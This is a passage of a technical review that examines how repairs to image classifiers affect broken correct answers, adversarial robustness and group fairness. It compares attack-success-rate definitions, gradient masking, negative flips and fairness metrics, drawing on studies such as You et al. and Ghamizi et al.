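Every attack has a limit on how much it may change an input. Raising the limit makes every model look weaker, so a robustness figure can't be interpreted without knowing the limit. You et al. set limits from 0.007 on ImageNet to 0.15 on MNIST, so the robustness of their ImageNet and MNIST classifiers can't be compared.

Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that withstand the attack:

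robust accuracy = inputs that withstand the attack / all inputs

It falls from 40 to 38 percent in the example, although ordinary accuracy rises.

The attack success rate (ASR) measures the opposite, how often the attack causes an error, but papers differ on which inputs to count. The example gives three different pairs of values:

| What counts as a success, and the denominator | Before | After |
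|---|---|---|
| Right answer becomes wrong, out of all inputs | 500 / 1,000 = 50.0% | 535 / 1,000 = 53.5% |
| Right answer becomes wrong, out of inputs that were right without the attack | 500 / 900 = 55.6% | 535 / 915 = 58.5% |
| Any wrong answer under attack, out of all inputs | 600 / 1,000 = 60.0% | 620 / 1,000 = 62.0% |

The definition in the bottom row is also called robust error, and it equals one minus robust accuracy.

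You et al. give the formula in the table's top row. Under that formula, ASR can't exceed accuracy, because only inputs that the model classifies correctly without an attack count toward it. But they report an ASR of about 80 percent for several repaired classifiers on CIFAR10S, where accuracy is about 65 percent. On ImageNet, ASR is between 80 and 85 percent and accuracy is between 70 and 72 percent. The reported values must follow a different definition, probably one of the other two in the table.

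An ASR of 80 percent means that only about 13 percent of the CIFAR10S inputs withstand the attack if ASR is a share of the correctly classified inputs, but 20 percent if it is the robust error. You et al. published their code and data, so anyone who needs the robust accuracy can check the replication package. Comparisons between repairs that leave accuracy nearly unchanged hold under all three definitions of ASR, because each then rises and falls with robust error.

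The top and middle rows' definitions of ASR are unreliable when accuracy changes a lot. Suppose a repair corrected nothing and broke 100 right answers, all on inputs where the attack could already cause an error. The classifier would now get 800 inputs right, and 400 would still withstand the attack. ASR would fall from 50 to 40 percent by the top row's definition, and from 55.6 to 50 percent by the middle row's. Both drops would make the classifier look more robust, although the repair only did harm. Robust accuracy would correctly stay at 40 percent, so it is the better figure to report alongside ordinary accuracy.

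### Robustness negative flips

Robust accuracy is a total, so it has the same weakness as ordinary accuracy. The fall from 400 to 380 could mean that 20 inputs stopped withstanding the attack, or that 45 did and 25 others started to. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, call the losses robustness negative flips (RNFs) and measure their rate:

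RNF rate = inputs that withstood the attack before and no longer do / all inputs = 45 / 1,000 = 4.5 percent

The change in robust accuracy is again the share of inputs that became robustly correct minus the share that stopped being robustly correct, or 2.5 − 4.5 = −2.0 percentage points.

An input that the repaired model gets wrong without any attack also counts as an RNF if it used to withstand the attack. At most 15 of the 45 lost inputs can be of this kind, because the repair turned only 15 correct answers into wrong ones. The repaired model still classifies the other 30 or more correctly when they are not attacked.

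Angioni and colleagues measured RNFs among seven published image classifiers, all trained to resist attacks. They replaced one classifier with another and attacked both on 2,000 test images. Even when the new classifier was more robust on average, the RNF rate was roughly 2 to 6 percent. In one replacement, robust error fell from 41.55 to 40.65 percent and the RNF rate was 6.30 percent, which means that 144 images gained protection and 126 lost it, for a net gain of 18. These results show that average robustness can rise while many images lose protection, but they don't indicate how many RNFs a repair would cause, because the classifiers were trained separately.

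Measuring RNFs requires a fresh attack on each model. Reusing the altered inputs from the attack on the old model takes less computation, but those inputs target the old model's weaknesses and can miss the new model's. Suppose the old classifier labels a pair of numbers positive when the first is above zero, and the new one does so when the second is. Both correctly label (0.6, 0.1) positive. An attacker who can shift the input by 0.2 does best against the old classifier by lowering the first number, which gives (0.4, 0.1), and both classifiers still label that correctly. Against the new classifier, the attacker would lower the second number, which gives (0.6, −0.1) and causes an error. Reusing the old alteration would miss this flip and make the new classifier look more robust than it is.

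A weak attack can make the RNF rate too high or too low. If it misses an error in the old model, the input is wrongly counted as robust, and a successful attack on the new model then looks like a loss of robustness. If it misses an error in the new model, a real loss goes uncounted. Angioni and colleagues therefore use the same strong attack on every model.

### Gradient masking

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which describes how the loss changes as each pixel changes. The attack changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats. If the gradient is zero or points in an unhelpful direction, the attack may fail even though a change within the allowed size would cause an error. This problem, called gradient masking, makes the model look robust when it isn't.

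An attack that follows the gradient can miss errors in a classifier that rounds its input. Suppose the classifier takes one number, rounds it to the nearest whole number and answers "positive" if the result is 1 or more. It labels 0.6 positive. Changing the input to 0.59 or 0.61 doesn't change the result, so the gradient is zero and the attack never leaves 0.6. But if the attack is allowed to change the input by up to 0.2, it could reach 0.45, which the classifier labels negative. Random shifts within that limit would find an error about one time in four.

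Gradients can be masked even when no one has deliberately added rounding. Multiplying all the final scores by a large number changes no labels or boundaries, but it pushes the probability of the winning class so close to 1 that the computer may round the loss to zero, and then the gradient vanishes as well. A repair that made a network much more confident could therefore, in principle, lower its ASR without moving the boundary farther from any input.

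Strong attack suites deal with masking by running several attacks that fail for different reasons and counting an input as robust only if it withstands all of them. One standard suite has four attacks. Two follow the gradient and adjust their own step size, one using the ordinary loss and the other a loss unaffected by rescaling the scores. The third searches for the smallest change that reaches the boundary. The fourth tries changes and observes the outputs without using gradients, so it would have a good chance against the rounding classifier. Other tools monitor an attack while it runs and flag known signs of failure, so the developer can fix the attack and rerun it.

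Adding an attack to the suite can only lower the measured robust accuracy or leave it unchanged. Even the lowest measured value is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack might find more errors. Proving that no harmful change exists requires a verifier like those 3M-DNN uses.

Angioni et al. ran 50 steps of a gradient attack with the loss that ignores rescaling. You et al. report their software library, Foolbox, and the size limits, but their description of the set-up does not name the attack, so it is hard to judge how well their measurements would detect masking. This matters most for large gains, such as Apricot's on MNIST, where ASR fell to about 23 percent after a repair that involved no attacked inputs. The gain may be real, but it would be much more believable if a second attack that doesn't use gradients confirmed it.

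### Gaps between groups

The simplest fairness measure is the difference in accuracy between groups. Accuracy rises from 91.0 to 93.9 percent in group A and falls from 86.0 to 82.0 percent in group B, so the gap widens from 5.0 to 11.9 percentage points. Overall accuracy still rises because four fifths of the inputs come from group A.

A gap in accuracy doesn't reveal which kind of error a group suffers. For a classifier with two classes, call one of them positive. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly positive inputs that the classifier labels positive, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative inputs that it labels positive. The average absolute odds difference (AAOD) is the mean of the two gaps:

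AAOD = ½ × (|TPR of B − TPR of A| + |FPR of B − FPR of A|)

Zero means no gap in either rate. To compute AAOD for the example, we need to know the true labels. Suppose that half of each group is positive and that the errors are spread almost evenly over the two classes:

| | TPR, group A | TPR, group B | FPR, group A | FPR, group B | AAOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 91.0% | 86.0% | 9.0% | 14.0% | 0.050 |
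| After | 94.0% | 82.0% | 6.25% | 18.0% | 0.119 |

AAOD matches the accuracy gap here only because the errors are evenly spread. If all 36 remaining errors in group B were positive inputs labelled negative, the group's TPR would be 64 percent and its FPR zero. AAOD would then be 0.181, while the accuracy gap would still be 11.9 points.

You and colleagues chose AAOD because Yang and colleagues, who compared thirteen methods for improving fairness, had found that it agrees best overall with other fairness metrics. But they define it ambiguously. They describe AAOD in words as a difference in true- and false-positive rates, which depend only on the labels the model assigns. Their formula, however, uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the positive class. Average confidence can change even when no label does, for instance if a repair lowers the model's confidence in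 correct answers for one group from 99 to 60 percent. That change may be worth measuring, but it is different from a change in true- or false-positive rates, and here too one would have to check the code to see which was computed.

For a task with more than two classes, Yang and colleagues treat each class in turn as positive and the others as negative, then average the results. CIFAR10S has ten classes, so a gap of 0.20 that affected a single class would add only 0.02 to the average. A developer who cares about one class should look at that class's result.

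Two other common measures compare how often each group receives the positive label, whatever the true labels are:

statistical parity difference = share of B labelled positive − share of A labelled positive

disparate impact = share of B labelled positive / share of A labelled positive

A fair result is 0 for the difference and 1 for the ratio. *FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for repairing networks to make them fairer, describes the common "80 percent rule", under which a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. US employment guidelines apply this rule to selection rates. The paper also notes that statistical parity is useful where reliable true labels don't exist, as in some hiring and justice decisions.

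### Why fairness metrics disagree

In the evenly spread version of the example, the repaired classifier labels 401 of the 800 inputs in group A positive and 100 of the 200 in group B. The statistical parity difference is −0.001 and the disparate impact is 0.998, both almost perfect, although AAOD has more than doubled. Group B receives as many positive labels as before, but more of them are wrong. If all of group B's errors were positive inputs labelled negative, disparate impact would be 0.64 and the classifier would fail the 80 percent rule.

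A classifier can also score well on AAOD but poorly on disparate impact. One that makes no errors has an AAOD of zero, but if 60 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B are truly positive, its disparate impact is 0.5. Repairing this would introduce errors, so a developer has to decide whether equal error rates or equal shares of positive predictions matter more.

Two groups can also have equal error rates when AAOD is not zero. Suppose again that half of each group is positive, and that the classifier mislabels 10 percent of the inputs in each group, so the gap in accuracy is zero. If all the errors in group A are negative inputs labelled positive, and all the errors in group B are positive inputs labelled negative, then the TPR is 100 percent in A and 80 percent in B, and the FPR is 20 percent in A and zero in B. AAOD is therefore 0.20.

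Similar conflicts occur in practice. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) measured how methods for reducing bias changed four fairness metrics. Reducing the difference in error rates often made the other three worse. The gap in TPR and the average gap in TPR and FPR consistently moved together, as expected, since both include the TPR gap. *FairGridSearch* (2024) also found that correlations between fairness metrics vary substantially across datasets and that some are negative.

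*Finding Representative Group Fairness Metrics Using Correlation Estimations* (2021) reports that fairness metrics were generally less correlated for neural networks than for the other models it examined, because networks can draw more complex decision boundaries. This is a reason not to rely on AAOD alone after repairing a network, even if it is the most representative metric on average.

AAOD does have an advantage for the face classifier, where neither class is a benefit. Swapping the positive and negative classes leaves AAOD unchanged, because it only switches the order of the two gaps being averaged. Disparate impact depends on which class counts as positive. In the version where it was 0.64, swapping the classes would make it 1.36. Disparate impact is a ratio of selection rates, so it makes more sense for hiring or lending, where people clearly want one of the two outcomes.

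### Percentage changes from a small baseline

You et al. report most side effects as relative changes (the change divided by the original value). On the face photographs, AAOD rose from 0.0202 to 0.0291 after repair with 3M-DNN, which they report as a worsening of 44.06 percent. The absolute change is 0.0089, or about 0.9 percentage points. On CIFAR10S, where AAOD was 0.3188 before repair, the same absolute change would be a worsening of 2.8 percent.

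A small absolute change can also rest on very few inputs. If the 1,976 photographs in the face test set were split evenly between the groups and classes, each rate would depend on 494 of them, and one changed label would move AAOD by about 0.001. The whole worsening of "44 percent" would then come from about nine photographs. (The real groups are unlikely to be so even, and a calculation based on confidences would behave differently.)

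Relative changes can rank results differently from absolute changes. INNER improved AAOD by 33.66 percent on the face photographs and by 8.23 percent on CIFAR10S, but the absolute reduction was nearly four times as large on CIFAR10S (0.0262) as on the face photographs (0.0068).

Relative changes in accuracy, by contrast, tend to understate improvements, because the baseline is usually large. Apricot raised accuracy on MNIST from 97.90 to about 99.06 percent, a relative gain of only 1.18 percent, but this cut the error rate by 55 percent, from 2.10 to about 0.94 percent.

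Relative changes can also hide different starting values. On CIFAR10S, You and colleagues report an ASR of 66.90 percent after Editable Training, an improvement of 23.98 percent, and 75.27 percent after GenMuNN, a worsening of 2.75 percent. These figures imply that the ASR before repair was about 88.0 percent for Editable Training and 73.3 percent for GenMuNN, although both comparisons should start from the same unrepaired classifier. Measured from 73.3 percent, Editable Training's improvement would be about 9 percent. The researchers ran some methods in a different software framework and converted the models afterwards, which may have affected the attacks.

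## How many correct answers do repairs break?

The broadest evidence on how many correct answers repairs break comes from You and colleagues, who ran sixteen repair methods on the same five classifiers under the same rules. Until then, researchers had mostly tested different methods on different data. For example, Apricot was tested only on CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures of everyday objects, and GenMuNN only on MNIST.

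### Sixteen methods and five networks

You et al. searched the literature and found 36 methods for correcting wrong predictions, of which 11 work at the model level, 11 at the layer level and 14 at the neuron level. They dropped one because of its age and 19 because they couldn't obtain, reproduce or adapt a working version. That left six model-level, two layer-level and eight neuron-level methods, so their results for layer-level repair cover only 3M-DNN and REASSURE.

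They paired five data sets with five networks of increasing depth:

| Data set | Network (layers) | Classes | Accuracy before repair | Repair images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | LeNet5 (8) | 10 | 97.90% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| UTKFace (faces) | FaceNet (11) | 2 | 90.33% | 1,976 | 1,976 |
| CIFAR10 (objects) | VGG16 (42) | 10 | 86.22% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR10S (objects, some in grey) | ResNet18 (69) | 10 | 65.54% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
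| ImageNet (photographs) | DenseNet121 (249) | 1,000 | 71.70% | 25,000 | 25,000 |

For each method, they first reproduced the published results, then applied it to these classifiers, keeping the default settings where they could. They kept the repair, validation and test data separate. On ImageNet, they drew the validation pictures from the training set. The network they downloaded had presumably already learned from those pictures, so they are a poor guide to how a candidate will do on new ones. The test figures don't have this problem.

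They ran each combination three times and compared the methods with t-tests, adjusted for the large number of comparisons. Three runs is not many for a method whose results vary as widely as INNER's. On CIFAR10, it corrected an average of 8.85 percent of the failures, with a standard deviation of 6.26 percentage points.

Of the 80 combinations of 16 methods and five classifiers, 17 gave no usable result. In ten of these, the method didn't suit the network or the data. REASSURE, for instance, needs at least three consecutive fully connected layers, and VERE, which uses a verifier to guide its changes, could run only on CIFAR10. Two more failed because 3M-DNN ran out of memory on ImageNet and NeuRecover, which compares the network with earlier versions of itself, found too little difference between versions on CIFAR10S.

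In the last five cases, the method ran but the network lost more than 10 percent of its accuracy. These cases were Editable Training on UTKFace, CIFAR10 and ImageNet, and Apricot and HybridRepair on ImageNet. You et al. label these runs "corrupted" and give no figures for them.

### What the averages hide

The other 63 combinations gave these averages:

| Level | Combinations | Mean relative change in accuracy | Mean RR | Mean NFR |
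|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 25 | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Layer | 6 | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Neuron | 32 | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

At face value, model-level repair corrects the most failures and breaks the most correct answers, but still slightly improves accuracy overall. However, if the +0.17 percent gain is a plain mean over 25 combinations, the individual changes add up to 4.25 percent, which is less than HUDD's gain of about 5 percent on CIFAR10S alone. Without that one result, the mean would be roughly zero.

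The five corrupted combinations are also all at the model level. If each had lost exactly 10 percent, which is less than any of them really lost, the model-level mean would be (25 × 0.17 − 5 × 10) / 30 = −1.5 percent, worse than the neuron-level figure. Leaving them out is reasonable when measuring what a releasable repair does, since no developer would ship a model that had lost a tenth of its accuracy, but it is misleading when estimating how likely a method is to work at all.

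The model-level repair rates in the detailed results average about 19.5 percent, not 14.82, and You and colleagues don't explain the difference. The mean NFRs aren't directly comparable, because neither layer-level method has a result on ImageNet, where several of the other methods broke many correct answers.

The researchers count only 11 of the 63 combinations in which a method corrected more than 5 percent of the failures without lowering accuracy, and ten of those were at the model level. A recount from their results gives 12. On some of these data sets, 5 percent amounts to only a few corrections. The MNIST classifier gets about 105 test images wrong, so correcting six is enough.

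Repairs also tended to do worse on the larger networks. Apricot corrected about 74 percent of the failures on MNIST but only 2.62 percent on CIFAR10S, and its ImageNet run was one of the corrupted ones. You et al. conclude that current methods suit small models better. That may be right, but each network in their study had its own data set, so they can't separate the effect of network size from that of task difficulty.

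### Counting flips in single runs

Multiplying the reported rates by the size of the test set gives approximate numbers of images, averaged over three runs:

| Method and data set | Failures corrected | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Apricot, MNIST | 78 of 105 | 20 of 4,895 |
| INNER, MNIST | 23 of 105 | 89 of 4,895 |
| VERE, CIFAR10 | 4 of 689 | 3 of 4,311 |
| Apricot, CIFAR10S | 90 of 3,446 | 133 of 6,554 |
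| HUDD, CIFAR10S | 990 of 3,446 | 659 of 6,554 |
| Editable Training, CIFAR10S | 1,257 of 3,446 | 1,245 of 6,554 |

Editable Training is the extreme case. You and colleagues write that it fixed 36.49 percent of faults and introduced 12.39 percent new ones. They don't name the data set, but the figures fit only CIFAR10S, where their detailed results give an NFR of 12.45 percent. (On MNIST, the only other data set where the method survived, the NFR was 0.41 percent.) The flip identity then gives

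change in accuracy = 36.49% × 34.46% − 12.45% = 12.57% − 12.45% ≈ +0.1 points

In the reported results, accuracy fell by about 0.1 percent, so the identity holds apart from rounding and variation between runs. A developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the repair had done almost nothing, although it had made 19 percent of the previously correct answers wrong.

The relative NFR for this repair is about 55 percent, well above the 30.5 percent that Yan and colleagues measured between two separately trained ImageNet networks. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different data. Some of the flips may also come from the retraining itself.

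HUDD's run on CIFAR10S produced the best accuracy result in the comparison. Accuracy rose by about 5 percent in relative terms, from 65.5 to roughly 68.8 percent. The NFR was 6.59 percent, so HUDD broke a tenth of the answers that had been correct, or two for every three failures it fixed. ASR worsened by 8.65 percent of its starting value. AAOD worsened by 6.99 percent, from 0.319 to about 0.341, so the gap between colour and grey pictures widened.

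Whether this is a good repair depends on the use. The extra 330 or so correct answers per 10,000 pictures are almost entirely a benefit when sorting a photo archive that nobody has looked at yet. But if users have learned where they can trust a system, 659 new mistakes may outweigh that benefit. You et al. recommend HUDD to developers who want to preserve overall accuracy, but the figures support that advice only for developers who care about little else.

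HybridRepair's printed NFR of 34.27 percent on CIFAR10S is inconsistent with its change in accuracy, and the model-level mean suggests that the decimal point is misplaced. Twenty-five NFRs with a mean of 1.94 percent add up to 48.5. Apricot, Editable Training, FSGMix and DeepRepair account for 28.6 of that, which leaves about 20 for HUDD and HybridRepair together. An NFR of 3.43 percent would fit within that remainder, and it is much closer to the 2.8 percent that the accuracy figures imply.

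### Why stronger repairs tend to break more

Because a network uses the same weights for every input, a repair also shifts the scores of inputs it wasn't aimed at, and a larger shift can overturn more answers. If the correct class leads by 0.3 on a picture, a repair that changes that lead by at most 0.2 can't break the answer, but one that changes it by 0.5 can. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) makes this argument about model updates in general. It attributes negative flips, in which an update turns a right answer wrong, to small leads, or margins, which allow a slight shift in the boundary to overturn even a confident right answer.

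This explanation fits the results for Editable Training, where the share of inputs broken was thirty times as large on CIFAR10S as on MNIST. A classifier that gets a third of its images wrong probably has many more correctly classified images close to the decision boundary than one that gets 2 percent wrong.

Across methods, You and colleagues found that larger changes to the model usually came with more flips. DeepRepair, which fine-tunes on altered pictures, had a mean NFR of 0.48 percent, against 2.25 percent for Apricot, which rewrites the weights and retrains. Among neuron-level methods, Arachne's mean was also 0.48 percent and I-REPAIR's was 4.05 percent. Editable Training was in the best statistical group for RR and the worst for NFR. (They also cite VERE's "average" of 0.06 percent as a sign of what careful methods can do. It comes from one data set, on which VERE corrected about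 four images.)

This tendency has exceptions. On MNIST, INNER corrected fewer than a third as many failures as Apricot and broke more than four times as many right answers, starting from the same network. So some methods make better use of their changes, and the total amount of repair can't be the only factor in how many correct answers break.

A more controlled experiment comes from Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *RepTran*. RepTran extends Arachne to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The researchers tested it on a transformer that classifies images, which they trained on two data sets with 100 and 200 classes. They chose 18 frequent kinds of mistake and repaired them one at a time. Their break rate, like Arachne's, is a share of the answers that were right before:

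| Choice of weights | Weights changed | Targeted failures corrected | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepTran | 472 | 74.7% | 1.5% |
| Arachne | 11 on average | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random | 472 | 8.3% | 0.2% |

The last row is the most informative, because changing 472 random weights corrected few answers and broke few, while changing 472 weights that strongly affect the failing inputs corrected and broke many. The damage from a repair therefore seems to depend more on how influential the changed weights are than on how many are changed. Still, when Ishimoto and colleagues let RepTran and a modified Arachne change more weights, both methods usually corrected more answers and broke more, though the balance between corrected and broken answers hardly improved beyond 236 weights.

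Ishimoto and colleagues consider the trade-off reasonable, because the break rate never exceeded 5.7 percent while the repair rate reached 95.2 percent. But the break rate is calculated over far more images than the repair rate. For the most frequent confusion between two classes in the 100-class data, the repair corrected 20 of 21 test images (95.2 percent) and broke about 80 of 9,118 (0.9 percent). In the worst case, RepTran corrected 12 of 13 targeted images and broke about 490 others. It may also have corrected some failures it wasn't targeting, which neither rate counts, so the effect on accuracy could be milder. Even so, a developer would need a strong reason to accept that many new errors in exchange for 12 corrections.

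RepTran's objective helps explain the imbalance. It adds the average score on the right answers to ten times the average score on the targeted failures. In that worst case, the repair set contained 32 targeted failures and probably around 17,000 right answers. If all of them entered the calculation, as the paper's definition implies, each failure had a weight of 10/32 and each right answer a weight of 1/17,000. If the loss per answer was equal, one correction would have offset about 5,000 broken answers.

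RepTran is the closest thing to a 2026 follow-up to the sixteen-method comparison, but it covers a different architecture and doesn't measure robustness to attacks or fairness. Nobody seems to have repeated the original experiment with more runs or with settings tuned to each network. Tuning could change the ranking, since a method may do badly on ImageNet simply because its default settings suit images of digits. Both experiments used only image classifiers.

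### How this compares with replacing the model

Developers break right answers whenever they replace a model, whether or not they are trying to repair anything. Yan and colleagues established the size of this effect in 2020, and their ImageNet figures give a useful yardstick. The table puts them beside three of the repairs that You and colleagues ran on the same data set. All the rates are shares of all test images, and the networks differ:

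| Change to an ImageNet classifier | NFR |
|---|---|
| Train the same small network (ResNet-18) again | 6.44% |
| Replace it with a larger one (ResNet-50) | 4.89% |
| Replace a much older network (AlexNet) with a far better one (ResNet-152) | about 3% |
| Repair with INNER | 5.30% |
| Repair with FSGMix | 3.51% |
| Repair with DeepRepair | 1.02% |

A repair can thus break far fewer correct answers than replacing the network, but it doesn't always. Moving to ResNet-50 also cut the error rate from 30.2 to 25.9 percent, so it corrected nearly two answers for every one it broke. FSGMix raised accuracy slightly on ImageNet, as it did on every data set, but broke correct answers on about 880 of the 25,000 test images.

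Starting from existing weights, as many repairs do, does not rule out flips. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned two networks from the same ImageNet weights to recognise plants and animals, and 7.77 percent of the test images were classified correctly by one and incorrectly by the other. In a separate test, they continued training an old model on new data, and it also lost some of its correct answers. The study by You and colleagues did not include continued training as a control, in which a network trains for longer on the repair set without any special method. This would have shown how many flips were due to the repair method and how many to further training of any sort.

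Recent language models show the same pattern when their developers release a new version. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of successive open models in which the newer version was 4 to 20 percentage points more accurate on average. On a small set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of those. Each update therefore lost at least 8 percent of the old version's correct answers (10 out of 125), compared with 7 percent for the move from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50.

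Sheng and Lu also tested whether the lost answers were the ones the old model had been least sure of, as the picture of a boundary would suggest. On a broad multiple-choice test, the old model had been less confident in a randomly chosen lost answer than in a randomly chosen kept one 74 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the pair of versions. On the programming problems, the figure was 44 to 64 percent, which is close to guessing. One wrong line can make a program fail even if the model was confident in the rest, so the model's average confidence may be a poor predictor of how easily an update will break the program.

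## Do accuracy repairs weaken adversarial robustness?

You et al. also attacked every repaired classifier and compared its attack success rate (ASR) with the original's, because counting flips doesn't measure whether right answers have become easier to attack. By a count of their detailed results, ASR rose in 37 of the 63 combinations of method and data set, meaning robustness got worse. It fell in 25 and stayed the same in one.

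This is weak evidence that repairs generally weaken adversarial robustness. If a repair were as likely to help as to hurt, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 16 percent of the time. Even that figure assumes the results are independent, which they aren't, because all the methods tried on a data set start from the same classifier. The direction also varied with the data. ASR rose for 10 of 14 methods on MNIST, 9 of 15 on CIFAR10, 9 of 13 on CIFAR10S and 5 of 9 on ImageNet, but for only 4 of 12 on the face photographs.

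### Results by method

You et al. report the ASR after each repair and its relative change, so the ASR before the repair can be calculated by division. The table shows the ASR before and after repair, in percent, for five methods. A dash marks a run in which the network lost more than 10 percent of its accuracy.

| Method | MNIST | Faces | CIFAR10 | CIFAR10S | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
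| Apricot | 76.9 → 23.2 | 85.7 → 91.5 | 65.0 → 20.9 | 75.4 → 76.2 | – |
| Editable Training | 78.7 → 15.9 | – | – | 88.0 → 66.9 | – |
| FSGMix | 81.6 → 82.3 | 85.9 → 85.0 | 65.2 → 65.4 | 80.4 → 80.5 | 85.0 → 82.3 |
| DeepRepair | 82.0 → 84.8 | 84.7 → 81.5 | 67.1 → 68.6 | 80.9 → 80.6 | 82.2 → 81.5 |
| INNER | 80.9 → 99.7 | 86.5 → 86.4 | 65.5 → 58.0 | 76.4 → 79.9 | 84.1 → 81.0 |

Apricot and Editable Training improved robustness by far the most, cutting the attack success rate (ASR) on MNIST by 69.87 and 79.76 percent of its starting value, respectively. (The paper's discussion gives Apricot's gain as 73.97 percent, but that is its repair rate.) INNER's ASR rose by 23.24 percent on MNIST, where the attack then succeeded almost every time, but fell by 11.40 percent on CIFAR10. REASSURE, which patches the network near the failing inputs, raised ASR by 10.26 percent on MNIST. HUDD has the worst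 record, as You et al. report that it raised ASR on every data set, including by 7.36 percent on MNIST and 7.79 percent on CIFAR10.

They conclude that model-level methods are the most likely to preserve robustness. But the two best methods and the worst one are all model-level, so a method's level is a poor guide to its effect on robustness. They also call Editable Training the most stable choice because it never lowered robustness. But it produced a usable network on only two of the five data sets, and its ASR had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on both.

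The study's explanations for individual methods are guesses, and some are inconsistent. One is that I-REPAIR got good results because it changes only the weights that matter most for misclassified inputs. But Arachne selects weights on much the same principle, and it had the worst robustness of the neuron-level methods.

### Different starting points

Starting values differ between Editable Training and GenMuNN on CIFAR10S, and they also differ for other methods and data sets. On MNIST, they range from 76.9 to 82.0 percent. The gap is wider on the face photographs, where HUDD's results imply a starting ASR of 73.8 percent, compared with 84.7 to 86.5 percent for the methods in the table.

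Most of the calculated values are exact tenths of a percent, which suggests that You and colleagues measured the original classifier's ASR separately for each method. The classifier seems to have stayed the same, because dividing the fairness results for the faces in the same way gives 0.0202 every time. The variation in ASR therefore probably comes from the attack or from the conversion between software frameworks.

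The choice of baseline matters for HUDD. On the faces, its ASR rose from 73.8 to 76.8 percent, a worsening of 4.07 percent. But 76.8 percent is lower than the ASR of any other repaired face classifier in the table. If HUDD had started from Apricot's 85.7 percent, the same final ASR would count as an improvement of about 10 percent. The claim that HUDD harms robustness everywhere therefore depends partly on the baseline. The MNIST result is firmer, since HUDD's final ASR of 86.5 percent is above all the starting values there.

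On CIFAR10S, GenMuNN worsened ASR by about two percentage points, although the repair changed none of the model's answers on ordinary test pictures. Its small mutations may have moved the decision boundary without changing a label. The simpler explanation is that two measurements of the same robustness can differ by two points.

Repeating the runs doesn't remove this kind of error. The three runs of DeepRepair on CIFAR10S had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, but if the starting value subtracted from them is off by five points, the calculated change is too. Nearly all the changes for FSGMix and DeepRepair are smaller than the spread in starting values, so they can't reliably be called gains or losses. The changes that clearly exceed this spread are Apricot's on MNIST and CIFAR10, and those of Editable Training and INNER on MNIST.

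### Was the attack strong enough?

Apricot cut the attack success rate on CIFAR10 from 65 to 21 percent without training on any adversarial images. This could mean that Apricot is an easy way to make a network robust, or that the attack failed for some other reason.

You et al. don't name the attack, but two of the six works they cite for its settings have "PGD" in their titles. PGD (projected gradient descent) is the standard attack that follows the gradient in many small steps. However, the reported numbers look more like results from a weaker attack.

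The evidence for this comes from *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023), which examines common flaws in experiments on testing and repairing networks. In its attacks on an ordinary CIFAR10 classifier, the limit was 8/255, or about 0.031, the same as You and colleagues used for that data set. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step, left 30.5 percent of the pictures correctly classified, while PGD left none. In the sixteen-method study, a starting ASR of 65 percent means that between 21 and 35 percent of the pictures withstood the attack, depending on how the researchers defined ASR. That is close to the FGSM result and far from the PGD one, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two networks differ.

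After Apricot's repair, between 65 and 79 percent of the CIFAR10 pictures withstood the attack, again depending on the definition. The most robust classifier that Ghamizi and colleagues tested is a much larger network trained on attacked pictures and extra data. It classified 75.7 percent of pictures correctly under FGSM and 66.6 percent under AutoAttack, a suite of four strong attacks. Apricot is very unlikely to have matched this by averaging weights and training on ordinary pictures. Ghamizi and colleagues also fine-tuned their ordinary classifier in seven ways, one of which mixed in attacked pictures, and none of the resulting classifiers got more than 4.7 percent of pictures right under AutoAttack.

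Apricot's gain is therefore probably an artefact, at least in large part. Gradient masking could produce it, for instance if Apricot's repeated training made the network much more confident. You et al. attribute the gain to the information that Apricot takes from its submodels, but they can't distinguish that explanation from masking with the attack they used.

After Ghamizi and colleagues fine-tuned their ordinary classifier on attacked pictures, it was 85.0 percent accurate under PGD, 68.9 percent under FGSM and only 36.6 percent under AutoAttack. The first two numbers are suspicious on their own, because PGD, a gradient attack with many steps, should find at least as many errors as FGSM, which takes one step. A developer who ran only PGD would have overestimated the network's robustness by more than a factor of two.

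A weak attack can also exaggerate a loss of robustness. A strong attack might already have succeeded on almost every MNIST digit before INNER repaired the network. If so, the network had little robustness to lose, and the rise in ASR to 99.7 percent would mean that the repair made errors easier for a weak attack to find.

### What happens to networks that start out robust

You et al. don't describe training any of their five classifiers to resist attacks, and ordinary image classifiers have almost no resistance to a strong attack. This affects the whole comparison, because asking whether a repair weakens robustness is more useful for a network that has some.

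Ghamizi and colleagues tested five such networks. Their designers had used adversarial training, in which the computer attacks the training pictures as it goes along and teaches the network to classify the altered versions correctly. Ghamizi and colleagues then fine-tuned each network for 40 more passes through the training pictures, this time without attacking them. They tested accuracy on 1,000 ordinary pictures, on attacked versions of the same pictures, and on 1,000 pictures with natural corruptions. The table gives the results in percent, with the ordinary classifier in the first row:

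| Classifier | Ordinary pictures | Under AutoAttack | Corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8 → 94.6 | 0 → 2.2 | 57.5 → 70.4 |
| Engstrom | 87.0 → 93.5 | 49.3 → 30.7 | 71.6 → 78.8 |
| Carmon | 91.9 → 95.0 | 59.5 → 6.6 | 69.2 → 73.3 |
| Rebuffi | 92.2 → 95.7 | 66.6 → 19.7 | 72.6 → 74.6 |
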